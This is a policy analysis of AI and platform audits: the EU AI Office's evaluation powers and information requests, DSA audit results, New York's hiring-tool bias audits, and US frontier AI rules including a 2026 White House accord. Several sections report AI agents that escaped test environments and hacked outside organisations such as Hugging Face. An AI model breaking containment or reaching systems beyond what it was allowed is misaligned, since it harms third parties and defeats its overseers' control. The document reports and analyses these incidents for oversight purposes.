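The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can choose experts through an open call, keep a standing list of suitable people, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or use the EU's procurement procedures. The developer has no say in the choice, whereas under the Code of Practice it selects its own outside evaluators.

The Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that an expert shares with a developer when judging the expert's independence. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests, remain independent throughout their appointment, and protect confidential information with suitable security measures.

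The Commission weighs these links, and a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Brundage and colleagues found that developers mostly share non-public information with outsiders under contract, so a strict ban could exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer again may hesitate to publish a damaging finding about it.

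A developer can object to an expert. If it claims that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria, its evidence must show this "manifestly and unequivocally" for the expert to be removed. This makes it harder to delay an evaluation by challenging the expert.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's law firm represents developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

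The Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

The questions about evaluators matter because the Code does not define "appropriate" access. The Office could compare the answers to learn whether one developer lets outsiders fine-tune its models while another only lets them send queries. It was asking developers to describe the access they give others, but had not yet demanded access for itself.

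Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some developers had received no questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Christoph notes that, under Commission guidelines, developers that have not signed the Code can expect more requests and will have to give more detail. Without the names, outsiders cannot check whether the Office has treated non-signatories differently.

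Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's new rules on AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but must obey a formal decision. The 2024 text of Article 91 obliges developers to supply what the Commission requests, without distinguishing between the two, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

In practice, the Commission seems to proceed in two steps. Euractiv reports that if a developer does not answer the first request, the Commission can send a second, and the developer then risks a fine for not answering. Compared with a developer that does not answer, one that gives misleading information in response to the first request has less protection, because Article 101 also allows fines for that.

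In October, the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the Office considered those documents insufficient. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Scientific Panel contributed questions to the requests. The Office asked both companies to report all cases in which their models had broken out of containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed.

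In early December, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this statement from Bloomberg, along with reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The statement is good evidence that no Article 92 evaluation of either company's models had begun. It does not rule out an unannounced evaluation of another developer's model, but the Commission's published accounts of its early enforcement describe only information requests.

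Formal proceedings would not necessarily lead to an evaluation either. The Commission opens them to prepare for a possible fine, and it can demand access to a model before or after doing so.

### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The October requests raised a legal question about the AI Act's scope, because the Act mainly regulates products on the EU market and the agents had escaped during internal tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an outside evaluator, also investigated the incident. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

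A developer could argue that Article 92 does not yet let the Commission evaluate a model that is still in the laboratory. The article covers only general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition of these excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers have argued that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act's scope.

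Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market". He sees no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models. Some of those powers make little sense before release, because the Commission cannot recall a model that nobody outside the company has received.

The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. This is a sensible reading of a duty to prevent harm, because a developer that considered containment only at release would be too late to stop an escape during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

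The Commission has already applied the Act to one such incident. In May, OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required.

The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The argument that a test becomes a real-world test when the agent starts attacking real companies is weaker than it first appears. The Act defines real-world testing in terms of AI systems tried out for their intended purpose, and none of these developers intended its agent to break into a stranger's computers.

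The outcome of a case could depend on when the developer released the model. If the model was already on the EU market when the agent escaped, the developer could not rely on the exclusion for models not yet on the market. If the developer released it afterwards, the Commission could examine whether the developer had assessed the risks properly throughout development. The Commission's position is weakest if the developer deletes the model without ever releasing it.

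Even then, the Commission could ask what the incident reveals about the developer's other products. Suppose a company sells Model A, and its experimental Model B escapes. If both run on the same infrastructure, the failure might show that the company's risk assessment for Model A was wrong. That would give the Office a reason to request information about the escape, but a weaker basis for demanding Model B's weights.

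Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping their commitments under the Code of Practice. Both have promised to reassess risks after serious incidents. Pandit also warned that a developer can respond to an order by saying it has fixed the problem or switched models. Regulators could instead impose conditions on future work, such as cutting off internet access until the developer solves the safety problem.

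The implementing regulation partly supports the Commission's view, because its interim measures include preventing a model from reaching the market. This would make little sense if the Commission could never act before release. But the Commission must first find a likely breach of the Act, and an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act to activities the Act exempts. If a developer challenges an order over an unreleased model, the EU's courts may have to decide the question.

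### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

In June 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures, which Virkkunen gave to the European Parliament, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity, and the EU's cybersecurity agency gave further support.

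The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The safety unit had about 40, a quarter of that number, but the comparison is rough because other units may also supervise these models. Even if those 40 people did nothing else, there would be only about three to eight for each of the 5 to 15 companies expected to fall under the Code's safety chapter. The Digital Omnibus has also given the Office more AI systems to supervise.

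Even with the legal power to demand weights, the AI Office needs people with the skills to use them. An evaluator may need to write software for an unfamiliar model, run long experiments and distinguish a real fault from a technical error. Access to the developer's own infrastructure could spare the Office from buying expensive machines, but it would not replace those skills.

The Scientific Panel could supply some of that expertise. According to the European Commission, the panel's 60 members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in academia. They include Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Miles Brundage, who led the writing of *Frontier AI Auditing*. But the members have other jobs, and in November they were still planning the panel's first work on evaluations and the main systemic risks.

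Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but that the Commission must give it political backing, resources and expertise. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Permanent teams could notice a problem that a developer had left out of its documents, but they would need even more specialists.

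Martino Lena argues that access alone is not enough because developers still decide much of what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. For example, one developer might stop after ten failed attempts to make its model plan a cyberattack, while another continues for a month. Both could report finding no dangerous ability. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices so that the Office could see and compare them without prescribing one method for every developer.

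## What has happened where outside audits are already compulsory?

Most of the AI Act's outside checks have yet to begin, but two other laws already require companies to undergo independent audits. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest services to hire an auditor every year and give it access to their data and offices. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, and the auditor needs little more than a spreadsheet to carry it out.

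| | DSA, Article 37 | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit? | Platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large | Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city |
| What may the auditor see? | All relevant data and premises, with answers to its questions | No right of access; the calculation needs only numbers of applicants and selections, or scores |
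| What must the auditor report? | Whether the service complies with each duty that applies to it | Selection rates and ratios, without a verdict |
| Who enforces the law? | The European Commission | The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
| Highest penalty | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one |

### What a DSA auditor may see and must do

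The Commission designates a service as very large if about 10% of the EU's population, or 45 million people, use it each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Designated services have extra duties. Every year, they must assess the "systemic risks" they create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children (Article 34), and they must take measures to reduce those risks (Article 35).

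Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles the auditor to all relevant data, entry to the company's premises, and answers to spoken or written questions. A notified body under the AI Act has to try other reasonable means before it examines a model, but the DSA sets no such condition. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that the right to data extends to algorithmic systems, including the recommender systems that choose the posts or videos each user sees.

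The company chooses and pays its auditor. The Commission set out the audit method in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436, which also tells companies how to verify an auditor's skills and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

An audit starts with the company handing over its own benchmarks, such as how quickly it aims to answer a complaint. The auditor sets criteria for each duty, gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. It must analyse algorithmic systems, and test them if it still has "reasonable doubts". It must also consider whether the company looked diligently for systemic risks and whether its countermeasures are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

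The auditor's conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor that cannot get enough evidence may issue a "disclaimer of opinion" instead. One negative conclusion makes the whole audit negative. The company then has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. It must later publish the report, but it can remove confidential information.

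### Two rounds of opinions

Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024, and 23 published reports a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results. KPMG audits some of these platforms, including TikTok, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived.

| Overall opinion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
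| Positive with comments | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 (Snapchat) |
| Positive | 0 | 1 (the pornography site Stripchat) |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook and Instagram) |

The report counts in the 2024 column are calculated from KPMG's percentages. In an earlier article, KPMG counted 18 negative reports for that year, perhaps because it classified missing opinions differently.

The overall opinions look worse than the opinions on individual duties, of which only 11% were negative in 2024 and 6% in 2025. The positive share rose from 72% to 79%. These percentages exclude duties that an auditor declined to judge. The second round also included four new platforms, which makes the two years harder to compare.

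Wikipedia received no negative audit opinions in 2024 but had the largest share of any service in 2025. KPMG's counting method may partly explain the change. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty within the article, so a single failure could count several times.

Auditors gave negative opinions much more often on some duties than on others. Under Article 16(5), a platform must promptly tell people who report illegal content what it has decided and how they can challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of the opinions on this duty were negative, compared with only 5% on the central duty to assess systemic risks and 9% on the duty to reduce them.

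Platforms may really be better at managing risks than at sending notifications, but a late notification is also much easier to prove, because an auditor can compare two dates. To fail a risk assessment, an auditor has to decide what a competent assessment would have found, and most auditors avoided that judgement.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked whether the right procedures and documents existed. The DSA requires a platform to carry out a new risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular launch should already have prompted an assessment.

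### Broad access, narrow questions

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Their reports suggest that lack of access was not the main problem. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, even on matters under investigation. At YouTube, EY inspected the recommender system's documentation and code, which outside researchers rarely see.

EY used that access to confirm that the main factors in YouTube's recommendations matched the ones YouTube describes to the public. But EY declined to give any assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. A parent could therefore learn from the YouTube audit that the company had described its system accurately, but not whether the system steers teenagers towards harmful videos.

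The delegated regulation partly explains this caution, because it requires tests of algorithms only where the auditor has reasonable doubts. Holznagel answers that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have already given plenty of reasons for doubt about recommender systems. The rule also sets only a minimum, so an auditor without doubts may still run tests.

Auditors also hesitated to say what the law means. In its audit of Facebook, EY mostly copied the DSA's wording for its criteria and added definitions from Meta, Facebook's owner, where they existed. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Meta defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. It took "frequently" posting illegal content to mean at least seven infringements in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours.

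Publishing these definitions is useful because campaigners and regulators can now argue that seven is too many. But a company that writes its own definition can pass an audit by choosing an easy one. The result depends on the criterion, as it did in the COMPAS dispute, and here the audited company supplied part of that criterion.

Holznagel gives an example of what this approach can miss. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this option on after users chose it. EY's reports did not mention the problem, and Holznagel suspects that EY never asked whether the law requires the choice to be effective.

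The accountants have a reasonable defence, because nobody had settled how to measure a platform's effect on elections or public health, and the delegated regulation tells auditors to draw on the company's benchmarks when they set criteria. A court might later disagree with a firm that invented a stricter test. Holznagel accepts that bolder auditors would reach more varied conclusions, but thinks this would help the law develop, much as differing rulings from courts of first instance do.

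Some useful tests would need no special access. EY described inspecting "a submission" to check whether Facebook confirms receipt of a report of illegal content. It could have sent hundreds of reports from different kinds of account and timed the replies, as researchers did under an earlier German law. The 2025 paper *Doing Audits Right?* discusses how auditors could also sample a platform's content and analyse whether it is legal.

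KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) makes the same audits sound more demanding. It says that auditors used "substantive" testing, alone or combined with checks of internal controls, for 79.5% of the procedures. Substantive testing means examining the results directly instead of relying on the company's own controls. This does not contradict Holznagel, because opening a single record is also a substantive test. According to Albert, researchers who compared the reports often could not tell how much evidence supported an opinion.

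### The duties that auditors would not judge

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including assessing systemic risks and protecting children. KPMG left out six of TikTok's. Both did so because the Commission was investigating the platforms over the same duties. Nine of the 19 reports contained more than one disclaimer, though not all for this reason.

The auditors were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects the firms also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

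Holznagel finds no basis for this practice in Article 37, which requires auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for investigations. The platforms had not withheld anything, and a company can remove sensitive details from the published version. His argument is the stronger one, because somebody else may always hold evidence that an auditor lacks, and the auditor can state what an opinion is based on. An investigation also suggests that something may be wrong, so the practice leaves gaps where an independent opinion would be most useful.

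In the second round, auditors still reached no conclusion in about 18% of cases on the duty to assess systemic risks and about 14% on the duty to protect children. Albert warns that if auditors also stay silent while a company appeals against a decision, a duty could go unjudged for years. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted the disclaimers.

The Commission can act without an auditor's opinion. In 2024, AliExpress's auditor declined to judge how the shopping site handled systemic risks. The Commission has since fined the company €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

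### What happens after a critical audit

X, formerly Twitter, hired the consultancy FTI Consulting for its first audit. FTI did judge the duties under investigation, and it was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risks. It found that X had not properly analysed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but did not produce the document. FTI could report this but could not force X to hand the document over.

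FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X had treated the policy purely as a safeguard. FTI thought leaving the posts up could also create risks, and that X should have assessed both effects.

X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risks from its first auditor, FTI, arguing that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might reach different conclusions. For the next audit it hired BDO, which followed the industry guidance and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. KPMG found no negative opinions on individual duties in BDO's report, but still classed the report as negative overall because of the number of investigations. FTI's report was 350 pages long and BDO's was 86.

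The DSA allowed X to replace an auditor that had criticized it, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. The switch does not prove that X wanted a more lenient auditor, but X and AliExpress were the only two of the original 19 services to switch, and X's new auditor belonged to a group that had already announced how it would treat investigations.

A company can also keep a critical auditor and ignore its findings. FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of children for two years in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning in the reports published in late 2026, but only a regulator can force Pornhub to introduce the checks.

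The effect of auditors' findings depends on what the Commission does with them. By January 2026, according to KPMG, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information under the DSA. Fifteen had led to investigations, two of which ended in binding promises from the company and one in a fine. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. It had not yet ruled on the systemic risk failures that FTI had reported a year earlier.

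### Data for researchers

The DSA also gives data access to people the company has not hired. Under Article 40(4), "vetted" researchers can obtain non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU or assess a platform's measures against them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the application and sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides whether to make them. A university team studying a CV-screening tool under the AI Act would not have this backing from a public authority.

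This system became usable on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules came into force. The Commission has also opened an online portal for applications (Compact, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

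Article 40(12) gives researchers a separate right to data that anyone can see on the platform, and they can use this right without vetting. For example, they might collect public posts about an election without copying them one at a time. Non-profit groups qualify as well as universities.

The Commission enforced this right in its December 2025 decision against X, which also found that the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were making such access too difficult. The auditors had been less helpful. The first-round reports for both Facebook and TikTok gave no conclusion on Article 40(12), and in the second round auditors reached none in about a quarter of cases.

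Their opinions on vetted access are even less informative. KPMG reports that no auditor gave a negative opinion on any part of Article 40 in 2025, but also that platforms received no requests from vetted researchers during the audit period. Auditors marked the duties as not applicable for roughly half the services, and for the rest they approved policies and forms that nobody had yet used.

Platforms and researchers may also disagree about what the right covers. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the detailed rules define "data", which allows companies to offer ready-made, anonymous statistics. Those statistics may suit someone counting how often users see a type of post, but they are of little use to a researcher who wants to read what people wrote. Burnat and Davidson cite their own separate research on X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta, where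 limits on automated data access prevented outsiders from checking the companies' claims.

### ChatGPT and other AI services

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive this status, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* states that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. These include the yearly audit and access for researchers.

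The first designated services published their audits about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, the public would see ChatGPT's first audit in spring 2028.

The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many other conversations involve no web search, and it is unclear whether the audit will cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission agrees, an auditor could ask how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager. Otherwise, the audit might concentrate on how ChatGPT selects and cites sources.

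It is also unclear how much of the underlying model the auditor could examine. The words "all relevant data" are broad enough to support a request for training records or internal test results, and perhaps for the model itself. But an auditor who followed the approach of the first DSA reports could inspect all of this and still decline to give an opinion on how the model behaves.

AI features within other designated services already fall under the DSA. Scott and Jahangir found that companies treated generative AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 risk assessments and as part of almost every kind of harm in their 2026 assessments. Google added the risks that people will use AI when they are thinking about suicide and that they will form unhealthy attachments to chatbots.

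X's assessment shows why an outsider needs to check such documents. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent. X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to create, but mainly discussed the danger from images made elsewhere. An auditor with access to Grok's records could check whether that is the main source of danger, unless the auditor again declines to judge matters under investigation.

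### New York's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to hire or promote people only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

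Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for jobs through a CV-screening tool, which selects 200 of the men (20%) and 120 of the women (15%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.75.

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The law does not require calculations for age or disability.

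The auditor can do all of this without running the tool or seeing its code, model weights or training data. The employer could email the applicant numbers, which are sensible evidence for such a narrow question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of small models and found that extra data and computing power improved estimates of gaps between groups more than deeper access to the model did.

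Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. US agencies that enforce employment law have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, and look more closely for discrimination when a ratio falls below it. The tool in the example would have reached 0.8 if it had selected eight more women. But the employer complies with the law by publishing the 0.75, and may keep using the tool. Other laws forbid discrimination in hiring, so the published figure might help a rejected applicant sue.

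The numbers can also come from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose the tool selects 100 of 1,000 men and 110 of 1,000 women at a second employer. Together, the two employers select 300 of 2,000 men (15%) and 230 of 1,800 women (12.8%). The combined ratio of 0.85 looks acceptable, although the first employer's ratio is still 0.75.

A New York auditor has far less discretion than a DSA auditor. Two auditors given the same data should report the same ratio, so an employer has less to gain from looking for a lenient one. But the employer has a great deal of discretion, because it decides whether it needs an audit.

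### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors can conclude that it does not need an audit, and outsiders cannot see how much weight its recruiters actually give the score.

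In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers were following the law. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that job applicants are supposed to find. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice about using a tool.

The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, since some may have used no automated tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell an offender from an employer with nothing to publish.

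Nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law did not apply to them. The published audits are therefore weak evidence of how fair hiring tools are across the city.

The DSA avoids most of this problem because the Commission designates the companies that need an audit, based on how many users they have. A platform can dispute the count but cannot exempt itself unnoticed. This method would be harder to apply to thousands of employers, because outsiders cannot see most of the software they use.

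### The review of the city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's own checks.

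*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the city's department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17. These were only possible breaches, since the team faced the same uncertainty about scope as Wright and colleagues, but the department had evidently missed a good deal that outsiders could see.

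The department had the most trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Job applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so an employer that discloses nothing may be less likely to face a complaint than one that publishes an incomplete report.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, which would push the department towards looking for breaches itself. According to DCI Consulting, the city agreed to adopt most of them. DLA Piper told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the "significant enforcement gaps" in its advice to employers.

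Better inspections would catch employers that plainly use a covered tool without an audit. They would be less effective against employers that interpret the definition of a covered tool narrowly, unless the city also demanded evidence of how recruiters use the scores. Even perfect enforcement of Local Law 144 would not stop employers from using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.75. Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell people when they use it.

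## Do American laws and pledges require outside auditors for frontier AI?

No U.S. federal law requires frontier AI developers to undergo an outside audit. Illinois is the only state that requires one, and its audits begin in January 2028. Six companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

| | Is an outside audit required? | By whom, and how often? | What may the auditor see? | What happens if the developer refuses? |
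|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No; large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Not applicable | No right of access | Nothing, unless the developer has promised outside tests |
| White House accord | Promised, but not by law | An "independent external auditor or evaluator"; no interval fixed | Not defined | No penalty |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yes, from 2028 | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer, every year | "All materials reasonably necessary" | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
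| Federal bills | Not law; they would set up government evaluations | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Not settled | The government could block a dangerous model |

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework sets out the company's procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act works in much the same way. DLA Piper (2026) compared both with the Illinois law and found all three very similar, except that only Illinois requires audits.

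SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none can say so and still comply. The law gives evaluators no right of access, so a developer can turn one away without violating it.

Because a developer must follow its framework, a voluntary promise in it can become binding. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test every new model for its ability to help make weapons. If it then releases a model without those tests, the state can take action against the company. But the company can later weaken the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

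Campaigners pushed for a compulsory audit in both California and New York, but neither final law kept the requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York has since amended the RAISE Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the amended version as following the same template as California's law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change in Illinois as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification.

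### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, though both have signed the EU's Code of Practice.

The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

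- The company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
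- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause on hacking followed the escapes from testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a similar incident that Meta had disclosed.

An auditor may have to test a control by attacking it, for example by trying to get a model out of its test environment, rather than just reading the company's containment policy. But the accord does not commit the companies to letting the auditor run a model, see its weights or interview staff. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also does not specify who is qualified to do the work, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish the reports or send them to a regulator.

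The original text had no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House announced some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
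| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls on safety |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The last item is only an aim, according to the White House statement that Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

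The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, which the audited companies will write themselves. An auditor hired in December might be asked to help draft those standards, and would then be checking its own work.

A company that shuts its auditor out would face no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump himself called the commitments "morally binding" and told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to examine them. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with misuse. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for misleading consumers and so is the agency most likely to act on a false claim about an audit.

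### Is an undefined audit worth having?

Desai mainly objects that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might give a team of specialists six months with its most capable model, while the other gives an accounting firm two weeks with its policy manuals. Both could truthfully say they had hired an external auditor by 31 December. Desai also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system, especially if they never learn what the auditor left out.

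Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and would probably gain from rules that only established firms could meet. So would another working auditor, whose Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Their interest is a reason to be wary of the rules they propose, such as accreditation, but the gap they describe is plain from the accord itself.

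The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a right of access to data and premises, and a detailed regulation sets out audit methods, yet many auditors still declined to judge how algorithms behave. The accord provides neither access rights nor rules on method, so its auditors will find it even easier to avoid hard questions.

Other critics doubt that audits of any kind are enough. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

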